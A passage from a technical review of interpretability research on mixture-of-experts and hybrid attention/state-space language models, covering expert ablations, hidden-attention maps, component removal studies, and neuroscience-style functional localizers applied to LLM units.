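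No one appears to have published a parameter decomposition of an MoE model. Bushnaq and colleagues say that these methods apply readily to any architecture, but discrete routing would be a problem because the search for the worst masks follows gradients, which miss the effects of re-routing. Keeping the original selection of experts fixed would avoid this problem but would leave the router's choices unexplained.

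In an MoE, if the router's choice of experts is held fixed, any expert it leaves out has no importance for that token, so the routing would already provide some of a decomposition's minimality. It is unknown whether the subcomponents inside the running experts would stay within single experts or extend across several, as subcomponents do across attention heads.

### Many small experts

Researchers who design readable experts mostly make them smaller and more numerous. Three designs do this in different ways.

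*Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) runs every expert instead of selecting a few. In its μMoE layer, expert $n$ is a matrix $W_n$, and the output for an input $z$ is

$$y = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n W_n z$$

The coefficients $a_n$ add up to one, and many of them can be exactly zero. Storing thousands of separate matrices would be impractical, so the layer builds them all from $R$ shared rank-one matrices:

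$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{nr}\,u_r v_r^\top$$

Separate matrices for 256 experts that each map 768 numbers to 768 would need about 151 million parameters. The shared version with $R = 512$ needs about 0.9 million. Because the experts are different mixtures of the same components, a researcher can switch one off but can't delete its weights without affecting the others.

The evidence of clearer experts comes mainly from image models. In a layer with 32 experts, one expert handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, while in a layer with 256, many experts each handled a single kind of image. Some of this difference follows from the number of experts alone. The images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories, so an even division would give each expert about 31 categories in the layer with 32 experts and about four in the layer with 256. Group size similarly made expert paths look more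 coherent than individual experts. The paper reports accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks in language and vision models of up to 100 million parameters, but its evidence of specialisation in the language model is only qualitative.

*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves of experts in each layer. Any first half can combine with any second half, which gives $512 \times 512 = 262{,}144$ experts per layer. The number of parameters therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts. The researchers picked out experts associated with a subject, a programming language or toxic text and switched them off, which reduced the corresponding ability much more than others. They report that the model performs competitively with dense models of the same total size. Here too the experts share parameters, because each half belongs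 to 512 of them.

MoE-X, described in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025), keeps larger experts but aims to make the neurons inside them interpretable. The design builds on the fact that an MoE layer is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward layer in which most neurons are off. Yang and colleagues make the activity inside each expert sparse as well, and change the router to favor the experts in which the fewest neurons would be active. In models trained on chess games and ordinary text, they report neurons that were easier to interpret than the features of sparse autoencoders, with performance comparable to dense models and lower perplexity than GPT-2.

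### Experts with a single neuron

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduce each expert to one neuron. Their companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), gives the update, which can be written as

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in T} g_i\,u_i\,\text{SiLU}(v_i \cdot h)$$

SiLU is the standard form of the Swish function. Each expert reads the token's vector along one direction, $v_i$, and writes along another, $u_i$. The router also differs from the usual kind in that it reduces the token's vector to 64 numbers and selects the experts whose stored vectors, called centroids, are closest in direction to this reduced vector.

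The models have 8 layers of 1,024 experts and between 76 and 84 million parameters. With the geometric router, perplexity was 33.93 when each layer selected 12 experts at once, and 34.62 when it selected four at a time in three rounds. Perplexity with an ordinary linear router was 32.76, so the geometric router's was at least 3.6% higher, although the models also differed slightly in size. The paper does not report perplexity for a dense model.

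Ternovtsii and Bilak read the ten words that each of these experts promotes most strongly and judged about 15% of the experts to be clear specialists, in categories such as numbers or European capitals. They classed 65% as moderately polysemantic, which contradicts their description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction". Reading and writing along single directions doesn't guarantee a single meaning. Every neuron in an ordinary feed-forward layer does this, including the polysemantic ones, and VPD's rank-one subcomponents sometimes had two functions.

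The interventions show that removing a single expert can greatly change a model's prediction. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", the researchers zeroed the expert with the highest weight in the seventh layer, and the probability of "brain" as the next word fell from 15.6% to 3.9%. This was the largest effect they reported from removing one expert. Without results for non-medical prompts, it can't show that the expert is specific to medicine.

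They also masked an expert for words about time and one for places, which lowered the probability of such words by 34% and 23%. Masking experts for numbers and for linking words such as "moreover" had almost no effect, because the router rarely selected those experts on the test prompts. Masking a random expert also had no effect, but that is a poor control because a layer that selects 12 of 1,024 experts would rarely have selected the random one. Masking another expert that was active on the same prompt would have been a fairer comparison.

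Rewriting the output direction of the expert for places lowered the probability of place names by 46% and had no effect on control prompts. The advantage of geometric routing is that a researcher can look up what an expert does from its centroid. It does not make experts easier to steer, since similar steering also worked with linear routers.

To show that routing follows meaning, Ternovtsii and Bilak compared the word "bank" in "muddy river bank" and "The central bank", and reported that 86% of the experts differed. With four experts selected per round, this means the two uses shared one expert in each of the first two rounds (one out of seven different experts, or 14%) and two in the third. The paper doesn't compare two phrases about rivers, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the meaning of "bank" and how much from any change in the preceding words.

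### Autoencoders that contain experts

Some tools for studying models also use routing. Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, divide a sparse autoencoder into several smaller ones and add a router that sends each activation vector to one of them. A large dictionary of features then takes less compute to train. These experts are parts of the autoencoder, and the model under study can be entirely dense. Because the autoencoder's router groups the features, finding two of them in the same expert is no evidence that the model processes them together.

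## How attention and state-space layers share the work in hybrid models

Hybrid models are built with both attention layers and state-space layers. Both kinds carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and researchers want to know whether they carry different information. Attention is easier to study because each head computes a weight for every earlier token, and researchers can plot those weights. A state-space layer doesn't compute such weights as it runs, but researchers can derive them from its equations.

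### A state-space layer as a weighted sum

In its simplest form, a state-space layer keeps a single number, the state $h_t$, and updates it at each token $t$:

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from the current token and $y_t$ is the output. The factor $a_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $b_t$ how strongly the new input enters it, and $c_t$ how strongly the output depends on it. If the state starts at zero, substituting each state into the next gives

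$$y_t = \sum_{j=1}^{t} c_t\,(a_{j+1}a_{j+2}\cdots a_t)\,b_j\,x_j$$

The weight of an earlier token is therefore its writing strength, multiplied by every survival factor since then and by the current reading strength. With $a = 0.5$ and $b = c = 1$ throughout, the third output is

$$y_3 = 0.25\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 + x_3$$

With constant factors, all tokens would fade at the same rate, whatever their importance. Mamba instead computes the factors from the current token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write them as

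$$a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad b_t = \Delta_t B_t$$

where $A$ is a learned negative number and $\Delta_t$ is a positive number called the selection gate. Take $A = -1$ and $B_t = 1$. A gate of 0.01 gives $a_t = 0.99$ and $b_t = 0.01$, so the token hardly changes the state. A gate of 3 gives $a_t = 0.05$ and $b_t = 3$, so the token replaces almost everything in it.

One gate controls both writing and forgetting, so a detail lasts a long time only if the gate stays small at every later token. If $a_t$ is 0.999 for the next 1,000 tokens, 37% of the detail survives, compared with 0.004% if $a_t$ is 0.99.

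A real layer runs many of these recurrences in parallel, one for each number in the state of each channel. Ali and colleagues arrange the weights in a matrix, where the entry in row $i$, column $j$ is the contribution of token $j$ to output $i$. They call this hidden attention and calculate that Mamba models have about a thousand times as many of these matrices as transformers have attention matrices. To get a readable picture, they average the matrices over the channels of each layer and multiply the results across layers.

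### Why the map is not an attention pattern

Unlike softmax weights, hidden attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to 1. If a token has a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another, its average weight is zero even though it affects both channels.

A more important difference is that the weights of earlier tokens in a state-space layer can't vary freely from one output to the next. In the example above, the second token has a weight of 0.5 and the first 0.25 in the third output, and these fall to 0.25 and 0.125 in the fourth. The second token keeps twice the weight of the first in every later output, because the state holds only their mixture. An attention layer can give the first token all the weight at one position and none at the next. A larger state holds several mixtures, which later tokens can combine in different ways, but the number of independent combinations can't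 exceed the size of the state. Somvanshi and colleagues derive this limit formally and use it to explain why exact retrieval is hard for state-space layers.

The map also treats the gates as fixed. If a full stop has a very large gate and wipes the state, the map will correctly show that earlier tokens have no weight afterwards, but it won't show that the full stop caused this. To see the full stop's effect, researchers would have to change it and recompute all the gates, just as they have to recompute the routing to see the full effect of changing an expert.

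Another problem is that the $x_j$ in these equations isn't a single token. Before the recurrence, a Mamba layer mixes each token with a few of its neighbours and applies the SiLU function. *LaTIM* (Pitorro and Treviso, 2025) divides the result among the original tokens, so that each has its own contribution vector after the layer's remaining steps. The length of that vector is one possible measure of the token's influence.

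The division can't be exact, because SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. For example, SiLU(2) is about 1.76, but SiLU(1) + SiLU(1) is about 1.46. Pitorro and Treviso tried several approximations and found that applying SiLU to each part gave the smallest error. They also trained a version of Mamba without this SiLU step, which makes the division exact, and report that it performed as well.

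Researchers tested LaTIM's maps on models trained to copy a string, where each output should depend on the token it copies. For Mamba-2, a newer version of the architecture, LaTIM ranked the correct tokens with an average precision of 0.86 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.49 for hidden attention. For the original Mamba, the best LaTIM variant scored 0.47 and hidden attention 0.36. The maps can therefore identify the right tokens in a task with a known answer, but the test doesn't show how removing a token's contribution would change the output, so LaTIM is better suited to proposing hypotheses than to confirming them.

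### Alternating layers and parallel heads

One of the two main ways to combine attention and recurrence is an alternating layout, in which each layer contains one or the other. *Jamba* (Lieber, Lenz and colleagues, 2024) introduced the original Jamba model, which has four blocks of eight layers, with one attention layer in each block. In every second layer, an MoE layer with 16 experts, two of them active, replaces the feed-forward network. With only four attention layers, Jamba needs 4 GB to store attention's keys and values for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral.

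In a parallel layout, every layer gives the same input to both mechanisms and combines their outputs. Hymba has 25 attention heads and one Mamba head in each layer and averages the results, according to Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025), in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. The experiments in this section use these hybrids:

| Model | Layout | Recurrent part | Attention part |
|---|---|---|---|
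| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | alternating | 28 Mamba layers | 4 layers |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | alternating | 18 recurrent layers | 8 layers, each limited to a window of 2,048 tokens |
| Zamba2-1.2B | alternating | 37 Mamba-2 layers | 6 layers |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | alternating | 18 Gated DeltaNet layers | 6 layers |
| Hymba-1.5B | parallel | one Mamba head in each of 32 layers | 25 heads in each layer |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | parallel | a Mamba-2 path in each of 36 layers | an attention path in each layer |

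Gated DeltaNet is a form of linear attention. Despite the name, linear attention is recurrent and has a state of fixed size. The state is a matrix $S_t$ that links keys (vectors that serve as labels) to values, and the update is

$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

Here $k_t$ is a key of length one, $v_t$ is the value stored with it, and $q_t$ is the query that reads from the state. The gate $\alpha_t$ controls how much of the old state is kept, and $\beta_t$ controls how fully the new value replaces the old one. Suppose the state holds the value 5 under some key, and a new token writes 7 under the same key with $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ both equal to 1. Plain linear attention would add the two values and later return 12, whereas Gated DeltaNet erases the 5 first and returns 7.

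### Learning a task from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to its parameters. Lieber and colleagues noticed that a pure Mamba model was much worse at some in-context learning tasks. They trained three 1.3-billion-parameter models without experts and tested them on classifying film reviews. The attention model scored 84.1, the Mamba model 48.8 and the hybrid 90.9. The Mamba model often gave reasonable judgements in the wrong form, such as "Very Good" or "3/10", although the examples used only "Positive" and "Negative".

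Lieber and colleagues then looked for induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. They found 12 heads like these in the hybrid, spread over all three of its attention layers. Just before the model labelled a review, the head they plotted attended mainly to the labels in the earlier examples. They call this anecdotal evidence, and they report no results from removing the heads. They searched only the attention layers, so the finding doesn't rule out a similar mechanism in the Mamba layers. They suggest using hidden attention to look for one.

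Another of their experiments suggests that the Mamba layers give the attention layers information about token order. Attention by itself compares tokens without regard to their order, so transformers usually add explicit information about position. Jamba doesn't. In a 1.3-billion-parameter version with experts, adding it raised the average score on standard benchmarks only from 39.6 to 40.1 and didn't change how well the model predicted ordinary text. Lieber and colleagues think the Mamba layers already supply this information because they process tokens in order. They also mention evidence that transformers can learn position without explicit help, so the result doesn't prove that the Mamba layers are responsible.

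Wang and colleagues tested both parts of Hymba and Zamba2 by intervening on individual heads. For each task, such as naming a country's capital, they averaged a head's output at the last token of prompts with correct examples. They then inserted this average, $\bar a$, into a run on a prompt $\tilde p$ with shuffled examples and measured the change in the logit of the correct answer $y$:

$$\text{effect}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

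If the logit rises, the head's average output contains information about the task, and researchers call that output a function vector. Wang and colleagues ranked the heads by how much the logit rose and ran two further tests with the top 2% to 20%. In the first, they added the function vectors to prompts without examples to see whether the model would still do the task. In the second, they replaced the heads' outputs with an average over many tasks to see whether performance fell.

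In tasks that draw on facts learned in training, steering the attention heads raised accuracy considerably in both hybrids, while steering the Mamba heads helped only slightly. In Hymba, steering both types of head worked better than steering the attention heads alone. In tasks that depend on understanding a passage, such as detecting hate speech, steering the attention heads had smaller and less consistent effects, and steering the Mamba heads made both hybrids worse. Wang and colleagues conclude that attention heads primarily control in-context learning in hybrids.

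The evidence for Zamba2 is weaker than it looks. Its recurrent part is Mamba-2, and steering also had little effect in a pure Mamba-2 model. That model still learned from examples, and because it has no attention, its Mamba-2 heads must have been responsible. The small effect in Zamba2 might therefore show only that function vectors are a poor tool for studying Mamba-2. Wang and colleagues suggest that single Mamba-2 heads may be too small to hold a description of the task.

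Hymba is a better test, because steering did work in a pure model of the original Mamba type. But a Mamba head in Hymba is the entire recurrent part of a layer, while an attention head is one of 25, so the two kinds of head aren't directly comparable. Replacing the outputs of low-ranked attention heads in Hymba also did more damage than replacing those of its top Mamba heads. Wang and colleagues think this may be because Hymba averages the two parts in every layer. The safest conclusion is that much of the information about which task to perform passes through attention in these two models, and that Hymba's Mamba heads also contribute.

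### Retrieval without attention

The contrast is clearer in retrieval. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) tested whether Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two sizes of RecurrentGemma could retrieve a sentence about what to do in San Francisco from a collection of unrelated essays. They used 100 prompts of up to 4,096 tokens and gave partial credit for partial answers.

Switching off all the attention heads while the models were answering reduced accuracy to 0% in all three. The models had read the prompts with attention intact, so the information left in their recurrent states was not enough to reproduce the sentence. Repeating the text and the question, which can help purely recurrent models, made no difference.

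Michalak and Abreu also kept only the most focused heads in each attention layer, those that put most of their weight on a few tokens. They report near-perfect retrieval with about 15% of the heads, or 5 of the 32 in each attention layer of Jamba-Mini. But they also describe a curve in which Jamba's accuracy began to decline below 27 heads and dropped sharply to zero at 6, which doesn't fit well with the 15% figure. In the RecurrentGemma models, retrieval collapsed when only one or two heads per layer were left. A minority of heads seems to be enough for much of the retrieval, but the exact share is uncertain.

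The paper concludes that there is "complete functional segregation", with retrieval in the attention layers and general language ability in the state-space layers. The benchmarks only partly support this. Without attention, Jamba-Mini lost 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, but about 42 points on MMLU. With five attention heads per layer, it lost about six points on MMLU. According to the abstract, this preserves 84% of MMLU performance, but if six points were 16% of the original score, that score would be only about 38, less than the 42 points lost without attention.

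Michalak and Abreu attribute the large loss on MMLU to the need for retrieval in harder tasks. That is plausible, because each MMLU prompt contained five worked examples and the model had to match an answer letter to an option in the text, while the GLUE prompts contained no examples. If they are right, "retrieval" includes much more than finding a hidden sentence.

A bigger problem is that they never removed the state-space layers. If retrieval needs both kinds of layer, removing either will reduce accuracy to zero, so removing attention can't show that the other layers contribute nothing. One of their own experiments suggests that the two kinds cooperate. When they switched off RecurrentGemma-2B's attention during the prompt and restored it for the answer, accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 50.3% for the unaltered model. During the prompt, only the recurrent layers could have combined information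 from different tokens, and the attention layers could still find the sentence in those layers' output. However, the attention layers may have needed only the words themselves, without any context from the recurrent layers.

### How recurrent layers can direct a lookup

An attention head retrieves by comparing a query, computed from the current token's residual stream, with a key for each earlier token. Earlier layers therefore help determine the query, and in a typical hybrid most of those layers are recurrent. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) concludes that attention performs the retrieval but linear attention helps determine what the model retrieves. It found the same kind of representation and computation in hybrids with Gated DeltaNet and with Mamba-2. In larger models, the computation of what to retrieve was spread over several blocks.

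This account explains why removing attention destroys retrieval, but it still allows the recurrent layers to contribute. Suppose a prompt lists several people's phone numbers and then asks for the number of "the second person mentioned". A recurrent layer might work out that this is Maria, and an attention head could then find Maria's entry. Switching off the head would make retrieval impossible, while disrupting the recurrent layer would make the head return the wrong number. To tell these failures apart, a researcher has to examine the wrong answers as well as count the right ones.

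Hybrids can also do things that neither layer type can do efficiently alone, according to a mathematical argument in *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (Steifer, 2026). In the paper's task, the parity of some bits (whether the number of ones is even or odd) affects which stored bit the model must return. A hybrid can track the parity in a Gated DeltaNet layer. One attention head then retrieves the address of the required bit, and another retrieves the bit itself.

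With fixed-precision numbers, the hybrid needs a constant number of intermediate steps, regardless of input length. With only gated attention, the number of steps grows at least polynomially with input length, and a model with only Gated DeltaNet has no comparable solution. The proof shows that suitable weights exist for the hybrid, but training may not find them. It still shows that a strict division into retrieval and everything else would miss part of what a hybrid can gain from having both kinds of layer.

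### Removing either part of newer hybrids

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, removed each part in turn from Qwen3.5-0.8B and Falcon-H1-0.5B. These are some of their results, with perplexity measured on encyclopedia text:

| Model and removal | Perplexity | MMLU | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, intact | 7.6 | 0.489 | 0.516 |
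| Qwen3.5, no linear attention | 268,337 | 0.250 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3.5, no full attention | 625 | 0.214 | 0.341 |
| Falcon-H1, intact | 5.6 | 0.568 | 0.512 |
| Falcon-H1, no state-space path | 295 | 0.224 | 0.265 |
| Falcon-H1, no attention | 17.7 | 0.228 | 0.369 |

In HellaSwag, the model picks which of four endings best continues a passage, and chance accuracy is 0.25 on both benchmarks. Removing either part reduced MMLU accuracy to about chance, so both models need both parts. Removing the recurrent part raised perplexity far more than removing attention did. Borobia and colleagues conclude that the recurrent part matters most for predicting the next token.

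In Qwen3.5, however, a single layer could explain most of this difference. The researchers removed whole layers, including the feed-forward networks, and the model has 18 recurrent layers but only six attention layers. They therefore also ran five trials in which they removed six random layers. Perplexity averaged 41,154, compared with 625 after removing the six attention layers. They cautiously suggest that removing the attention layers does much less damage than removing arbitrary ones.

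But one of the five random sets included the model's first layer, which is recurrent, and removing that set raised perplexity to 204,370. The other four averaged 350. Removing the attention layers is therefore worse than removing six random layers, as long as the first layer isn't among them. Removing all 18 recurrent layers gave a perplexity of 268,337, which is not far above 204,370, so losing the first layer may account for much of that damage too. Removing the other 17 recurrent layers and keeping the first would be a more informative test.

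Falcon-H1 allows a fairer comparison because every layer has both an attention path and a state-space path, and researchers could switch off either one without changing the feed-forward network. Removing attention raised perplexity to 3.2 times its original value, while removing the state-space path raised it to 53 times. MMLU accuracy fell to chance in both cases. Without attention, the model could still predict ordinary text moderately well but couldn't answer exam questions presented with worked examples. We would expect this if attention mainly gives access to specific earlier tokens, since much of ordinary text is predictable from the last few words.

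These results don't show the reverse pattern, in which retrieval survives the loss of the recurrent path. That would be hard to demonstrate, because the model can barely predict text without that path. Removing a few recurrent layers at a time, and comparing how much retrieval and perplexity worsen, might separate the effect on retrieval from the effect on text prediction.

### Whether the state is too small

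The usual explanation for poor retrieval in state-space models, that a fixed-size state can't hold a long text, is only partly right. *Retrievit* (2026) tested Mamba models with state dimensions of 16, 32 and 64 on artificial retrieval tasks and reported better performance with larger states. But Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) show in *Beyond State Capacity* that Mamba models also fail when they need to remember very little.

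Two pure Mamba-2 models, with about 7 and 8 billion parameters, received a person's name followed by a long phone book and had to return that person's number. Because the name came first, a model could discard every other entry and keep only ten digits in its state. Accuracy still fell steadily as the phone book grew. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phone books.

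The word that flags the entry gives the model no new information about the number and makes the text slightly longer. To locate the failure, Yarden and colleagues compared entries with and without the flag in a version that used professions instead of phone numbers. They trained probes to read the right profession from the state after the model had passed the entry. The probes did better, and succeeded at earlier layers, when the entry was flagged. So without the flag, the models often failed to store the information properly in the first place.

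The selection gates were the cause. The researchers ran the same phone book with and without the flag, then copied only the gate values at the ten digits from the flagged run into the unflagged one. Accuracy rose almost to the flagged level. Copying the gates in the other direction lowered accuracy to the unflagged level. Multiplying the gates at those digits by a constant made retrieval nearly perfect, and shrinking them almost eliminated it. The state is therefore large enough to carry the number past all the other entries if the model writes it strongly enough.

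The models don't do this, because the gates depend only on the current token's vector in that layer. A digit can get a large gate only if earlier layers have already encoded in its vector that it belongs to the right person. Probes could detect an entry's relevance after one or two layers with the flag, but without it, detection kept improving for nearly ten layers, and the gates took several more to reflect that relevance. When the gates were patched in progressively more layers, the gains in accuracy came mainly from the early and middle layers, some of which came before the layers where unpatched gates reflected relevance.

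This is strong evidence because the interventions work in both directions and change only a few numbers. But it covers only one artificial task, with the question placed before the text. When the question comes last, the model has to store every entry in case it's needed, and the size of the state limits how much it can hold. Accuracy also fell with length even when the entry carried the flag, so the delay in recognising relevance isn't the only problem.

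Yarden and colleagues didn't test hybrids, but their result suggests another way attention could help. An attention layer near the start of the model could compare each entry with the name in the question and mark the match, much as the word "target" does. The later recurrent layers could then store the right number themselves. Researchers could test this by switching off the early attention layers while the model reads the phone book and checking whether the gates still pick out the right entry.

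### When a hybrid also has experts

Many current models combine recurrence with routing, but research on them mostly concerns performance. Lieber and colleagues compared a hybrid with 7 billion parameters to a version that also had experts. The version with experts had a higher average score on standard benchmarks (38.1 versus 36.6) and on a test of factual questions (18.9 versus 15.4). Because the experts also added parameters, this shows that the two designs work together but doesn't show that experts have an effect specific to hybrids.

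*Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) describes models well suited to studying the interaction. Each has 31.6 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active, and combines a few attention layers with recurrent layers and experts. The models differ only in the type of recurrent layer, apart from a small adjustment to keep their sizes equal. If the experts specialised differently in two of these models, the type of recurrence would be the likely cause, although each type would need several training runs to rule out chance. The paper compares the models' scores on knowledge, code, mathematics and common sense.

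Jamba-Mini also has experts, but Michalak and Abreu didn't record which ones ran in their experiments. Some of the 42 points lost on MMLU could therefore come from tokens being routed to different experts. Repeating the experiment with fixed routing would show how much.

Recurrence also complicates tests of experts. In a hybrid, an expert can change what later recurrent layers write into their states, and those states affect every following token. Suppose a model reads a name at token 10 and, with one expert masked, gives the wrong answer at token 500. The expert may have helped to store the name, to recognise it later or to produce the answer. Masking the expert only while the model reads the name, and then only while it answers, would separate storing the name from the other two roles. Copying in the recurrent states from an unaltered run would show whether the masking caused the error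 through those states.

The re-routing experiments by Xu and colleagues probably come closest to such a test, since they used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which belongs to a line of models that mix Gated DeltaNet with attention. But Xu and colleagues replaced experts only at the last token of the prompt and measured the prediction there, so no change could pass through a recurrent state to a later token. No published study seems to follow an expert's effect through a hybrid's memory, or test whether particular experts work mainly with attention or with recurrent layers.

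## Neuroscience methods for finding modules, applied to language models

Researchers who remove experts and check which abilities survive are using a method from neuroscience, which studies brains whose parts no engineer marked out in advance. Such methods also work on dense models. If training divides even a dense model into parts with different functions, then specialized parts can form without the MoE design, and the important divisions inside an MoE may not match the boundaries between experts.

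### What "module" means in the study of the mind

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the word "module" its strictest meaning in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). A module in his sense handles one kind of input, works quickly and automatically, and has its own neural circuitry, which can fail while the rest of the mind keeps working. It is also encapsulated, meaning it can't use what the person knows from other sources. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, the arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, even after you have measured both. Fodor thought perception and language had modules like this but general reasoning didn't, because reasoning can draw on anything a person knows. An expert in an MoE layer isn't encapsulated either, since it receives the token's whole vector, including everything earlier layers have added.

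The neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher's group described a face-selective region of the brain in 1997 and called it a module. Kanwisher works with a looser idea, functional specificity. A region is functionally specific if one mental process engages it strongly and others hardly engage it, even if the region is not encapsulated or innate. A still weaker claim is that a region or network has a preferred function.

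Suppose one region responds with a strength of 2.0 to sentences, 0.4 to lists of made-up words and 0.3 to arithmetic, while another responds with 2.0, 1.2 and 1.6. Both respond most strongly to sentences, but only the first is specific to language. A researcher who compares only the responses to sentences and made-up words would pick out both regions. The responses don't show that language depends on either region, because showing that requires evidence from damage to the region.

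### The brain networks behind the comparison

The language network is a set of areas in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, describe it as strongly interconnected, selective for language and causally important for it, regardless of how the language is taken in or produced. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, cite supporting evidence from patients with damage confined to these areas, who had severe trouble with language but could largely still do arithmetic, reason and infer what other people think.

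Other networks support those abilities. The multiple-demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes and part of the temporal lobe, becomes more active as almost any task gets harder, including mathematics, logic puzzles and memory tasks. The theory-of-mind network, centred on the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, is active when people think about what someone believes or wants. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) uses this division to define formal linguistic competence as the computations in the human language network. These computations handle the rules of a language and its patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. Using language to reason about the world also requires other networks.

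### How a functional localizer works

These areas lie in slightly different places in different people, so neuroscientists find them by what they respond to. The procedure, called a functional localizer, has four steps:

1. Choose two conditions that differ in the process of interest and are otherwise as similar as possible, such as sentences and equally long lists of made-up words.
2. Record how strongly each unit responds to many examples of both. In a brain scan, a unit is a small cube of tissue. In a model, it is a single number in the activations.
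3. Compute how reliably each unit responds more to the first condition, and keep the units with the highest values.
4. Study the chosen units using new data.

The usual measure of reliability is a t-value. If the unit's average responses are $\bar a_1$ and $\bar a_2$, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ over $n_1$ and $n_2$ examples,

$$t = \frac{\bar a_1 - \bar a_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

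With 240 examples of each condition, a unit whose averages differ by 0.3, with standard deviations of 0.5, has a t-value of 6.6, while one whose averages differ by 2, with standard deviations of 6, has a t-value of 3.7. The localizer therefore selects units with small, consistent differences over units with large, erratic ones, although a small difference may matter little to the output.

New data are necessary because some units always look selective by chance. If a model had 131,072 units and none distinguished the conditions, the top 1% would still have t-values above about 2.3 on the examples used to choose them. On new examples, their average t-value would be close to zero.

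### How a double dissociation works

A localizer shows what a unit responds to. To find out what depends on it, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability and spares another, and damage to a different part does the reverse. These invented scores are percentages of correct answers:

| | Grammar | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 90 | 80 |
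| After damage to A | 50 | 78 |
| After damage to B | 88 | 45 |
| After damage to C | 60 | 50 |

Damage to A lowers grammar by 40 points and arithmetic by 2. This result alone could mean that the grammar test is more sensitive to any damage. Damage to B rules that out, because it lowers arithmetic by 35 points and grammar by only 2. If both kinds of damage had reduced a single general capacity, the one that lowered grammar more should also have lowered arithmetic more. Damage to C lowers both scores, which is hard to interpret because grammar and arithmetic may both depend on C directly, or C may do something more basic, such as retaining the instructions.

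Neuropsychologists usually have to compare different patients, whose injuries they can't choose. With a model, a researcher can remove one component, restore it and then remove another. Researchers still dispute how much a double dissociation proves, but it is clearly better evidence than a single loss.

### A language network in language models

AlKhamissi and colleagues applied the human language localizer to ten dense models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used 240 sentences of twelve words and 240 strings of twelve non-words, and recorded the residual stream after every layer. A "unit" is one coordinate of the residual stream vector at one layer, so an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has $32 \times 4096 = 131{,}072$ units.

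They then set the most selective units to zero and tested the models on two grammar benchmarks and on GLUE. Removing the top 0.125%, or 164 units in the Llama model, lowered performance on all three, with a Cohen's $d$ of 0.8. Removing the same number of random units gave a $d$ of 0.1. Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the top 1% were removed, but still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when random units were removed.

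The benchmarks were separate from the localizer, so the units were chosen and tested on different data. On new text, the chosen units still responded most strongly to normal sentences and most weakly to scrambled non-words, as the human language network does. They also responded more strongly to ordinary language than to arithmetic or C++ code.

These results show that the units matter for language, but they don't show a dissociation between language and other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails every task given in words. This is the pattern in part C of the table, and it differs from the pattern in patients who lost language but could still do arithmetic.

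The random units are also an imperfect control. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a coordinate that is selective after layer 10 will often still be selective after layer 11. The localizer may pick the same coordinate in many successive layers, and zeroing it each time would prevent later layers from restoring it. Random units are more scattered. Some coordinates also carry far larger values than others, and zeroing those can severely damage a model regardless of what they represent. Control units with the same activation sizes and the same spread over layers would be fairer.

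### Localizers for reasoning and theory of mind

The same approach worked much less well for the other two networks. For the multiple-demand network, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard arithmetic, such as 151 + 192, with easy arithmetic, such as 7 + 15. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph or other record. Removing the selected 1% of units did more damage than removing random ones in three of ten models for mathematics and four of ten for theory of mind. They tested these models separately from the rest, and the effect was significant only in this group. Grouping models by their results before testing them exaggerates the effect in the chosen group.

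Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated the experiment on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. All were dense and had between 3 and 90 billion parameters. The researchers again tested the units on benchmarks separate from the localizer. Removing the top 1% of units did not do significantly more damage than removing random units or the lowest-ranked 1% on any of the six benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly more damage than removing the top ones. Removing units chosen by the mathematics localizer also hurt theory-of-mind scores more than removing units chosen by the theory-of-mind localizer.

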